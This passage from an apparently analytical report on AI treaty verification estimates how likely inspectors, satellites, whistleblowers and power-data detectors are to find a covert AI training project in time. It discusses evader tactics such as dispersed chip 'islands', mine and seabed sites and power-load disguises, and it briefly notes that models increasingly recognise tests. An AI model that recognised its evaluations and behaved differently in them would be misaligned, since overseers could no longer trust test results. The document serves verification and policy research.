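Scher lists eight measures against covert projects and gives whistleblowing the highest priority. The proposal includes anonymous channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that runs a covert project may never pay a penalty, so the verifier would probably have to fund the rewards itself.

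Monitoring researchers' employment is practical because the field is small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to the most advanced AI research. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring in financial records and follow up when a well-known researcher stops publishing or leaves for an unknown employer. They could also pose as a covert project to see who accepts a job. This would make recruitment harder for real covert projects, because candidates would have to worry that an offer was a trap.

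Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they can with staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

Lie detection would help only a little. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in practice. Suppose inspectors used it on 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom worked on a covert project. Even at 98% accuracy, it would flag 199 innocent people along with 49 of the 50. Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to investigate, but could not treat them as proof.

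Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, but doesn't estimate their chance of success. For the state project, if the intelligence service has a 2% chance per year of recruiting each insider it identifies, its chance of recruiting at least one by the deadline is 19% with five identified insiders and 57% with 20. But the service can't target insiders until it suspects the project exists or notices that certain researchers have dropped out of sight. If it identifies nobody, it has to rely on volunteers, and the chance could be as low as the 2.5% in the table. Past weapons programmes are a better guide than any of these figures, because foreign intelligence services were looking for them.

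### Traces left by the finished model

Uses other than cyberattacks could also expose a hidden model. A company might release a product that seems too capable for the computing power the company has declared, or a laboratory might publish a series of unexpected discoveries.

All of these have other possible explanations. The company may have found a better algorithm or improved a model that it was allowed to use. The attackers may have stolen another developer's model, or they may be very skilled. Scher notes that researchers still can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from the resources that went into it, so the verifier can't be confident that a given result required an illegal training run.

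Testing the model directly would provide better evidence, and Scher suggests that verifiers look for unexplained gains in capability. But verifiers can't test the model without access to it, and they won't have access if the project is entirely secret. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results less reliable. Scher concludes that such tests can only show that further investigation is needed.

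Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert model, then observes a wave of sophisticated cyberattacks. It would have expected such a wave with a probability of 30% if the model existed and 10% if it didn't. The chance that the model exists rises to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

This is a good reason to search harder, but the verifier still doesn't know where the training chips are. Tracing the attacks may not lead to them, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and the evader can run it elsewhere. An evader who uses the model only for internal planning or research may leave no visible evidence.

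Evidence from use also usually arrives after training has ended, and so after the detection deadline. The main exception is when an evader uses a partly trained model. Using a version saved when the single site passed 10²⁶ FLOP could attract attention more than a year before the deadline.

The typical error is to count this late evidence towards detection in time. Suppose a verifier has a 40% chance of finding a project by the deadline and, if it fails, a 50% chance of discovering it later from the use of the model. The chance of detection at some point is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, but the chance of detection in time is still 40%. The 30% chance of late discovery may deter an evader who fears punishment, and such a discovery may help the verifier find the chips before a second run.

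## Combining the stages into one probability

The estimates so far each cover one stage. To combine them, an analyst calculates the probability that the project escapes detection at every stage and subtracts it from 1. The result depends heavily on whether a project that escapes detection at one stage is more likely to escape it at the next.

### The basic rule

If the verifier has a chance p₁ of detecting the project at the first stage, the project escapes that stage with probability 1 − p₁. It escapes the second with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of escaping all n stages, so the cumulative probability of detection is

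P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is exact if each p is conditional on no earlier detection. For example, p₃ has to be the chance of detection at the third stage for a project that was not detected at the first two.

The stage probabilities below are chosen only to show the arithmetic:

| Stage | Stage probability | Chance of escaping so far | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
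| Construction | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Power supply | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Operation | 0.25 | 0.315 | 0.685 |
| Use of the model | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The chance of detection by the end of training is 0.685. Including the last row raises the total to 0.78, but evidence from use usually comes too late to stop the run.

If the evader already had its chips when the agreement began, the first row does not apply, and the total by the end of training is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.55. Removing the chip stage, which has a 30% chance of detection, lowers the total by only 13.5 percentage points because the later stages would have caught 55% of the projects that the chip stage caught.

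Analysts rarely know the probability that a stage will detect a project that earlier stages missed. They know roughly what share of smuggled chips investigators discover, or what share of large data centres satellites can pick out. These shares are averages over all projects, including those the verifier would have caught at an earlier stage.

### How far off the total can be

Suppose the four figures up to the end of training are averages of this kind. Of 100 covert projects, a verifier relying on one stage alone would detect 30 from chip purchases, 25 from construction, 20 from power supply or 25 from operation. The number it detects using all four stages depends on how many projects it would detect at more than one stage.

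The total is at least 30, because the verifier catches every project on the longest list. It is exactly 30 if every project on the other lists is also on that one. The total is highest if no project appears on more than one list, which gives 30 + 25 + 20 + 25, or all 100. In general, P is at least the largest stage probability and at most the sum of the stage probabilities (or 1, if the sum is above 1).

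An analyst who doesn't know how the stages depend on each other can therefore say only that the total probability of detection is between 0.30 and 1.00. It is 0.685 if the stages are independent, meaning that escaping one stage doesn't change the chance of escaping another.

Neither extreme is realistic. A total of 1.00 would require every project to make exactly one detectable mistake, while 0.30 would require every evader that hides its chip purchases to hide everything else too. The low extreme is somewhat more plausible, because an organisation that keeps one secret well often keeps others well.

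### Careless and careful evaders

To see the effect of skill, suppose half of all evaders are careless and half are careful:

| | Chips | Construction | Power | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.565 |

The average chance of detection at each stage is the same as before, but the average overall chance is 0.565 instead of 0.685. The verifier tends to miss careful evaders at every stage and catch careless ones at several, and the repeat detections don't raise the overall chance.

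Careful evaders make up a growing share of those still undetected as the project goes on. Out of 50 careless and 50 careful evaders, 25 careless and 45 careful ones escape the chip stage. The verifier would then expect to detect 45% of the 25 and 5% of the 45 during construction, which is 13.5 out of 70, or about 0.19. The average of 0.25 was too high because it included careless evaders who had already been detected. By the same calculation, the chance of detection is about 0.12 at each of the last two stages. Using these conditional figures in the basic rule gives the correct total of 0.565. By the end of training, 89% of the evaders still undetected are careful.

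The total of 0.565 applies to an evader picked at random, but a verifier worried about a capable state should use 0.23.

Better detection of careless evaders can also make the verifier look stronger than it is. Suppose a new customs database raises the chance of noticing a careless evader's chip purchases from 0.50 to 0.80. The average detection probability for the chip stage rises to 0.45, and an analyst who multiplied the averages would put the total probability of detection at 0.75. The true total rises only to 0.59, and the chance of catching a careful evader remains 0.23.

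Deterrence has a similar effect. If it discouraged half of the careless evaders and none of the careful ones, the verifier would face fewer projects but detect only 45% of them.

### What makes stages fail together

Careful evaders are one example of a shared cause, something that affects the chance of detection at several stages at once. Another is a security service that protects the whole project, because it may vet and watch the suppliers, builders and researchers who work at different stages. An analyst who treats a supplier's silence and an electrician's silence as independent will overstate the chance that someone talks.

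One cover story can also protect several stages. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes an evader who builds in a mine. That evader can use mining to explain the digging, the generators and the lorries. A verifier that believes this may dismiss all three, but if it finds out that the mine produces nothing, all three become suspicious at once.

The verifier can also have a blind spot. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how early inspections under nuclear non-proliferation agreements focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors measured nuclear material, checked building layouts and used surveillance equipment. These methods could back each other up inside a declared plant, but none would have led inspectors to a plant they didn't know about.

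A blind spot limits the total, however many stages the analyst adds. If a share s of projects falls entirely inside it, the total is

P = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)]

where each q is the chance of detection at one stage for the other projects. Suppose the blind spot covers 20% of projects and the average chances are still 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. The q values are then a quarter higher than the averages, and the total is 0.62. More stages could bring it closer to 0.80 but never above.

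Small sites are harder to find by almost every method, so averaging over large and small sites leads to the same error as averaging over careless and careful evaders. An analyst can largely remove this shared cause by estimating the probability of detection separately for each size. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods improves detection, but they point out that aircraft, like satellites, see only the outside of a building. A disguise that works against one will often work against the other.

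Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The methods compensate for each other only if they fail in different cases, and a shared cause makes them fail in the same ones.

A verifier can create some independence by choosing inspection sites at random. In Parshall's scheme, visiting one island's host has almost no effect on the chance of visiting another's, however careful the evader is. This makes very high detection targets practical. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run on islands of unknown size, raising the chance of finding at least one island from 95% to 99% takes about 9,780 inspections a year instead of 6,750.

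However, random selection doesn't make the results of the visits independent. The earlier 67% estimate for finding one of the 130 islands when half of the visits fail assumes that each visit fails independently. If all the islands use the same disguise, and there is a 50% chance that it fools every inspector, the chance of detection is about 45%, half of the 89% chance when visits never fail.

### Are six layers of verification independent?

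Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent". One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips: taps that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented.

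If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a project, six independent layers would together have a 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, chance of exposing it. Baker and colleagues grouped methods with similar assumptions and weaknesses into the same layer, which is a good reason to expect different layers to fail for different reasons, but they don't estimate how often two layers would fail together.

The claim is most convincing for declared data centres, where an engineer who knows what the chips are doing could still expose an operator who falsifies power meter readings.

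It is much weaker for a hidden cluster, because the verifier can't attach a network tap or a power meter to chips it hasn't found. One of the two layers based on attached devices therefore relies instead on tracking chips from the factory, and the other on tamper-proof servers that block prohibited work. The layer based on chip security uses a similar lock inside the chip. Baker and colleagues consider that lock only partly redundant, because the verifier would first have to find chip factories and possibly older clusters by other means. Chips made before the agreement would have no lock and might be missing from the tracking records, so a cluster built from them could escape all three technical layers.

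The three layers that rely on people are also all less likely to detect a project with few staff. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. An evader that managed with a small group of loyal and closely watched staff would have fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer targets for foreign intelligence services. Automating the work would have the same effect.

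For a hidden cluster, the six layers therefore look more like two groups, one based on chips and one on people. Assuming the groups are independent of each other, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%, if the layers in each group always succeeded or failed together, and between 51% and 88% if they were partly independent.

The range would be lower in the first years of an agreement. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. With only the three layers based on people, the chance of detection would be between 30% and 66%.

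Some links between the layers help the verifier, because trying to evade one detection method can make another more likely to succeed. An evader who wants to defeat the locks needs specialists to find flaws in the hardware or tamper with it, and any of them might reveal the project. An evader who builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work.

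### Adding up weak clues

The basic rule can also understate the chance of detection. It counts a stage only if its evidence is enough to act on, but a verifier can combine clues from several stages when none is sufficient alone. Scher and Thiergart give the example of underground construction, where signs of digging may not distinguish a data centre from anything else. Those signs would be harder to explain alongside a missing shipment of chips and a large new power line.

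The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing it if the site is covert, divided by the chance of seeing it if the site is innocent. If the clues are independent, the verifier can multiply their ratios:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose a verifier knows that one of 1,000 buildings houses a covert project. It looks for four clues: a link between the owner and a chip dealer, an unusually large cooling plant, a flat power load, and a former contractor's report of strict secrecy. Suppose also that each clue appears at 50% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10.

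Before the verifier looks for clues, the odds that a given building is the covert one are 1 to 999. One clue raises the probability to 1%, two to 9%, three to 50% and four to 91%. Looking for a clue and not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which roughly halves them. A building with three of the clues but not the fourth therefore has about a 35% chance of being the covert site.

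The verifier has to decide how many clues are enough for an inspection:

| Clues required | Chance that the covert site qualifies | Innocent sites that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94% | 185 |
| At least two | 69% | 14 |
| At least three | 31% | 0.5 |
| All four | 6% | fewer than 0.01 |

If inspectors visited every building with at least two clues, they would have a 69% chance of finding the project and would visit about 14 innocent buildings. The basic rule would give a zero chance of detection, because no single clue raises the probability above 1%.

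The verifier can also respond to weaker evidence with measures short of an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation, and then making more intrusive checks than the agreement would normally allow. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the suspect switch off its declared chips during the investigation. A request for clarification causes little disruption, so the verifier can make one at a much lower probability than it would need to demand a shutdown.

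*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* shows how well weak clues can add up at a single site. One disguise in the study hid 55% of the five-minute power recordings from the detector. Some of the disguised runs set off the detector in only 8–20% of recordings, compared with 1% for honest sites, so a single alarm meant little. The study therefore gave each recording a score of

e = 1 / (2√p)

where p is roughly the share of honest recordings that look at least as much like training. A recording in the most suspicious 1% scores at least 5, while a typical honest one scores about 0.7. The study multiplied the scores as new recordings came in and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. The average score for honest recordings is 1, so their product rarely gets that high. This method caught 68% of the disguised runs within an hour and all 200 within six hours. It raised 3 false alarms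 in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites.

More recordings helped because each one carried a little information. But for runs that the study's most effective disguise could hide indefinitely, the product didn't tend to grow.

Clues from different stages are useful only if someone sees them together, but customs officers may have the shipping records, an electricity company the meter data, and an intelligence service a contractor's report. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining scattered public data on computing hardware, by analogy with the checks banks use against money laundering. It mentions a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate how much computing power the country has.

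Multiplying likelihood ratios can go wrong in the same way as multiplying stage probabilities, because the clues may not be independent. Cold-storage warehouses, for example, have both large cooling plants and flat power loads. Suppose that, among buildings with a flat load, half of the covert sites and half of the innocent ones have a large cooling plant. A verifier that has already seen the flat load then learns nothing from finding the cooling plant. Two reports from the same informant should likewise count as one.

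A careful evader weakens all the clues at once. If each clue appeared at only 10% of its sites, the chance of finding at least two would fall from 69% to 5%. If the verifier uses these clues only when no single stage gives it enough evidence, they raise the chance of detection from 0.90 to 0.97 for the careless evader in the earlier example (using the 69% figure), but only from 0.23 to 0.27 for the careful one (using the 5% figure).

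### A separate estimate for each route

Design choices can shift the risk of detection from one stage to another, as with data centres on the seabed and in mines. The following figures are invented to illustrate this:

| | Construction | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Mine | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.505 |

Multiplying the averages would give a total of 0.475, which is below the true average of 0.505. Here the error is in the opposite direction from the example with careless and careful evaders. For two stages, the exact relationship is

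chance of escaping both = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the average chances of detection and c is their covariance, a measure of whether the two chances rise and fall together. In the seabed and mine example, c is −0.03. For the first two stages of the careless and careful example, it is +0.04.

Neither average matters much if the evader can choose its route, because it would pick the mine. The verifier should therefore plan for a total detection probability of 0.46. It would also be a mistake to combine figures from different routes. Taking the lowest figure in each column would give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, and taking the highest would give 0.70. Both totals are for an impossible project, with its data centre in a mine during construction and on the seabed during operation, or the other way round.

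The best route for the evader depends on where the verifier looks. Parshall calculates how many sites an evader would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with islands of different sizes. His inspection totals imply about 235,000 possible American hosts for an island of 16 chips, 21,000 for one of 128 chips and 700 for one of 2,048 chips. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 random visits a year for two years and recognise any island they visit:

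| Size of island | Islands needed | Chance if inspectors choose from all 235,000 hosts | Chance if they choose only from hosts large enough for this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 131 | 67% | 67% |
| 128 chips | 18 | 14% | 83% |
| 2,048 chips | 1 | 1% | 100% |

The evader would do best with a single large island if inspectors chose from all the hosts, but would do better with small islands elsewhere if inspectors visited only the largest hosts. The verifier therefore has to cover every size at once.

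Location involves a similar choice. Parshall estimates that one or two technicians could maintain all 130 islands if the islands were close together. But clustering them would add as much demand as about 2,600 homes to one part of the grid. Spreading them out would make the demand less noticeable, but more people would have to know about the project.

An evader could also split a project between routes, for example by running half the work in a hidden cluster and half in the idle hours of a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues note that their rule about the weakest route does not cover this possibility. Each half would be smaller and perhaps harder to detect, but discovering either could expose the whole project. If the two halves are detected independently, an even split has a lower overall chance of detection than a single route with a 46% chance only if each half's chance is below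 about 27%.

The evader may not be able to take the route with the lowest total probability of detection. It may lack a suitable mine, or that route may cost too much or take too long. The verifier can therefore use the lowest total among the feasible routes as a cautious estimate. The actual probability may be higher, because the evader may misjudge what the verifier can see and choose a riskier route.

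## Whether detection is likely before training finishes

A verifier that would eventually detect a covert project may not do so until training has finished. An analyst therefore needs to know how quickly the chance of detection rises and compare that with how long training will take.

### From stage chances to a yearly rate

If the hazard rate, λ, stays constant while a project is hidden, the chance of detection within t years is

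P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate is slightly higher than the chance of detection in a year. For example, a 20% yearly chance corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − 0.2), or 0.22 a year.

If the rate changes over time, the cumulative hazard H, the integral of the rate up to time t, replaces λt. A stage with detection probability p contributes −ln(1 − p) to H. If the stages are independent, these contributions can be added, unlike the probabilities themselves.

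The table converts the earlier estimates for the three reference projects into cumulative hazards up to the detection deadline. It applies to a verifier without access to the host country's electricity meters or buildings. In the insider row, the lower figures use the low leak rate and the upper figures use the FBI rate, except for the state project, where the upper figure assumes an intelligence service is trying to recruit 20 identified insiders.

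| | Islands | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | 0–0.02 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Satellites | 0 | 0.11–0.51 | 0.36–1.20 |
| Insiders | 0–0.15 | 0.01–0.39 | 0.03–0.84 |
| Total (H) | 0–0.17 | 0.13–0.95 | 0.58–2.27 |
| Chance of detection by the deadline | 0–16% | 12–61% | 44–90% |
| Equivalent chance per year | 0–8% | 4–26% | 24–66% |

A 90% chance of detection requires a total of 2.30, and only the top of the state project's range comes close. That is also the least likely part of the range, because a careful government would push the values in all three rows towards their lower ends at once.

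Access makes a large difference. In a cooperating country, 2,700 random inspections a year would add between 1.1 and 2.2 to the total for the islands. Meter data and inspections would add more than 2.3 for the single site, enough to reach 90% without other evidence.

### What a short deadline demands

Nuclear inspectors also aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025).

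Suppose a verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting a project within a two-year training run, counting only evidence from the run itself. It needs a detection rate of 2.30/2, or about 1.15 a year, which means a 68% chance of detection each year. But if the response takes six months, the verifier must detect the project in the first 18 months, and its chance of doing so is only 82%. The table shows how the response time affects this verifier and one with a steady 20% chance of detection each year.

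| Time needed to respond | Found in time at 68% a year | Found in time at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 36% |
| 3 months | 87% | 32% |
| 6 months | 82% | 28% |
| 12 months | 68% | 20% |

For a run of T years and a response time of r years, the rate needed for a 90% chance is

λ = 2.30 / (T − r)

If the response takes six months, a two-year run requires a detection rate of 1.54 per year, or a 78% chance of detection each year. If the response takes as long as the run, no detection rate is high enough.

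A faster response can therefore be as useful as better detection. If the chance of detection is 68% a year, shortening the response from twelve months to three raises the share of projects found in time from 68% to 87%. Daley describes an agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That would save some of the time governments would otherwise spend arguing about what to do.

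A verifier with a 20% chance each year of detecting a covert project would find 36% of such projects within two years and 89% within ten. A claim that spies have a 70% chance of finding a covert project is hard to use without a time period, because 70% implies a 45% chance each year if it applies to two years but only 11% if it applies to ten.

### When most of the evidence comes from construction

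Two verifiers can be equally likely to find a project by the end of training but find it at very different times. Suppose each has a 60% chance of finding the single site by month 44. One can detect it only during construction, from month 3 to month 18, while the other has a constant hazard rate throughout.

| Chance of detection | Construction only | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of construction (month 18) | 60% | 31% |
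| By the deadline (month 38) | 60% | 55% |
| By the end of training (month 44) | 60% | 60% |
| By month 120, if the site keeps running | 60% | 92% |
| By the deadline, if the search begins in month 18 | 0% | 34% |

The first verifier has more time to respond, because it makes all its discoveries at least 26 months before training ends. But it can't detect a building once construction is finished, so it has no chance of finding a site that the evader completed before the search began.

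Satellites mostly detect sites when they are new, since a new cooling plant is easier to notice than an old one. Insiders and random inspections provide a steadier chance of detection over time. An estimate of the chance of detecting a newly built site may therefore be much too high for one that predates the agreement.

Even if each project's annual chance of detection stays constant, the average among projects still undetected falls over time, because the verifier catches the careless evaders first. Suppose half of all projects have a 50% chance of detection each year and half have a 5% chance. The average in the first year is 27.5%. An analyst who assumed that this rate stayed constant would predict that the verifier finds 47% of projects within two years and 96% within ten. The true figures are 42% and 70%. The error is small over the length of a training run but large over a decade.

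### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. To decide how quickly it must detect a diversion, it estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

The estimate is deliberately cautious. The IAEA assumes that the country has already built the necessary workshops, tested the process with substitute materials, and made and tested the bomb's other parts. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb.

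Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared these conversion times with the agency's goals for detection:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
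| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran considers the shortest conversion time realistic. He estimates that in 1945 the laboratory at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

Cochran objects that the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a country could have its bomb parts before the inspectors noticed anything. Even if inspectors detected the diversion on the first day, he argues, the week or so that conversion takes would not be enough for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and for the board to report to the United Nations Security Council.

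Inspectors also don't always meet the goals. The advisers who proposed the original figures in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than needed to meet the goals.

### An equivalent for AI

For a covert AI project, the conversion time would be the time the evader needs to finish a banned training run from its current position. The table uses the earlier schedules and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Like the IAEA's estimates, it assumes the evader has tested its methods and makes no mistakes.

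| The evader has | Single site | State project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage but no building | 44 months | 31 months |
| Chips installed and tested | 24 months | 29 days |
| Half of the run completed | 12 months | 15 days |

If a response takes six months, the verifier has to act before the state project's chips are ready. An agreement that forbids only the training run would not let the verifier act in time. It would also have to forbid assembling a large undeclared cluster, so that the verifier could respond during construction.

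These times would need regular revision. Cochran mentions an argument that the IAEA should cut the amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium it considers significant by a factor of about eight, because a bomb needs less than the agency assumes. If AI algorithms improved threefold a year, they would justify the same reduction in less than two years.

The comparison is limited because the IAEA's goals apply mainly to material that a country has declared, so inspectors can return on a schedule and check whether any is missing. A hidden cluster has no previous inspection to count from, and the verifier may not know when the project started.

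### Why a covert project might take more than a decade

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario uses a much later endpoint. In it, the agreement delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, and the main danger from a covert project is that it might build superintelligence first. That would take a long programme of research, of which a single training run is only a small part.

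AI Futures Project argues that research speed depends heavily on compute. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. It says most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about 200 times less compute than everyone else's research combined. If each tenfold reduction in compute made progress six times slower, the covert project would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. A process that took two months with all the research compute would then take the covert project about ten years,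 with a range of three to twenty. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's conclusion as "somewhere north of a decade" for an evader using the 1.5% of compute that investigators fail to trace. The calculation here applies an estimate for a tenfold difference well beyond its original range, but it shows how the group could arrive at such a long delay.

A deadline that distant makes the verifier's task much easier. With six months set aside for a response, a 90% chance of detection within ten years requires only a 22% chance each year, compared with 78% for a two-year run. Members of the group think a project of this size would very likely be detected even without new technology, but they are much more confident that no such project would stay undetected until 2040 if reliable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without exposing secrets became available.

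The long delay depends on the covert project getting little outside help. It could steal the weights of a more advanced model, or train its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. AI Futures Project lists both as open problems. It also expects new algorithms to spread to covert projects. Because algorithms can be copied and chips can't, its plan relies on more compute for most of the progress it allows, not better algorithms. One critic asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms on its own.

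### MIRI's reply to the objection that countries would cheat

MIRI's researchers argue that a covert project would have to hide both its chips and its research, because MIRI's draft agreement would restrict both. This is their reply to the objection that countries would simply cheat.

One of them gives a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. At the rates used earlier, 10,000 H100e would take about four years to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run, and 500,000 would take 29 days. A verifier would therefore have years to find a project at the low end of MIRI's range, but could stop one at the high end only before training began.

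MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as the search continues and hardware breaks. It doesn't know of a good estimate of how long the chips last. If a tenth of them failed each year and the evader couldn't replace them, a ten-year project would get about as much computing as the full original stock could do in 6.2 years. Failures would matter much less for a two-year project.

Monitoring AI research could further delay the end of training. The same MIRI researcher guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on advanced AI. Limiting researchers' access to chips wouldn't be enough, because about two-thirds of the recent innovations in one study needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But a covert project could do without those 500 researchers if AI systems could replace them.

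MIRI also expects governments to respond forcefully. Leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would insist on more intrusive inspections if the existing ones left doubts, and might threaten to destroy a violator's data centres. If so, detection rates would be higher and responses faster than under an ordinary arms-control treaty. But this assumes that leaders share MIRI's view of the danger, and a government running a covert project presumably doesn't.

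An international authority could try to measure how far a covert project might get by running a closely supervised one with as many chips as an evader could plausibly have. MIRI's researcher is undecided about this, because the supervised project might create the same dangerous AI that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Why the warning might still come too late

Sceptics doubt that covert projects will keep needing large clusters. Astral Codex Ten supports *Plan A* but accepts that an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible once anyone can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

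How soon that happens depends on how fast algorithms improve. In 740 days, a single island of 16 H100s can perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/1,200 of 10²⁷. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the island could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run after about six and a half years of progress. If they improved by 50% a year, it would take almost 18 years. The real delays would probably be longer, because the calculation ignores the island's limited memory. Still, at today's pace of improvement, the verifier could lose the ability to find every dangerous cluster before a ten-year agreement ends.

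Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by comparing the tasks a verifier has to perform. As violations need fewer chips, the search for hidden clusters is the first task to fail. Monitoring declared chips remains possible because inspectors can check each one separately. Tracking new chips also remains possible, since even a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied.

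Daley questions how much a warning is worth even when it arrives. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China both continue to develop advanced AI but monitor each other to avoid surprises. A warning is useful if a small lead doesn't last, because the other side can catch up. But a large enough lead might bring a permanent advantage. A late warning would then be of little use to the country that had fallen behind, and the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

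### The same detection rate with different finish lines

Much of this disagreement is about how large the project is and when it counts as finished, not about the detection rate. The table assumes a six-month response and counts only evidence that appears after training or research begins.

| Project | Time to finish | Found in time at 20% a year | Yearly chance needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
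| 500,000 H100e, 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 days | 0% | impossible |
| 20,000 H100e, 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 years | 28% | 78% |
| 10,000 H100e, 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years | 54% | 48% |
| 500,000 H100e, superintelligence | 10 years | 88% | 22% |

The first and last rows describe clusters of the same size. An analyst worried about a single large training run would conclude that the verifier must catch the project during preparation, while one worried only about superintelligence could accept quite a low detection rate. Both could be right, since a government might complete a banned run within a month and still need ten more years to overtake everyone else.

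The sceptics also dispute the detection rate. They expect future dangerous projects to be small, and think a 20% annual chance of detecting one would be optimistic without access to meters and buildings.

### Will detection rates rise or fall?

Allison and Herzog modelled a similar race over nuclear weapons programmes, between technology that hides them and technology that detects them. They expect commercial demand to drive the technology for hiding, because AI that helps with engineering in general can also help build a bomb. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

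The model gives each side a score. The evaders' score, P, starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score, D, starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting an attempt is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

The first term sets a minimum detection chance of 10%, because there is always some chance that monitoring will find something. At the starting scores, detection is almost certain. The chance falls to 55% when the scores are equal and to 12% when the evaders are 10 points ahead. (An earlier formula in the article has the sign of P − D reversed.)

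Allison and Herzog also tested a "moonshot" programme that raises the detectors' score by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection more sensitive to a lead. They assume that countries start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average, and report how many attempts would go undetected in a decade. Dividing by the 0.5 attempts expected in that time gives the share detected:

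| Initial doubling time of evaders' technology | 36 months | 25 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders pull ahead, ordinary upgrades | year 6.3 | year 4.4 | year 1.1 |
| Attempts detected in ten years | 66% | 48% | 19% |
| Evaders pull ahead, moonshot | year 10.3 | year 7.2 | year 1.4 |
| Attempts detected in ten years | 99% | 74% | 22% |

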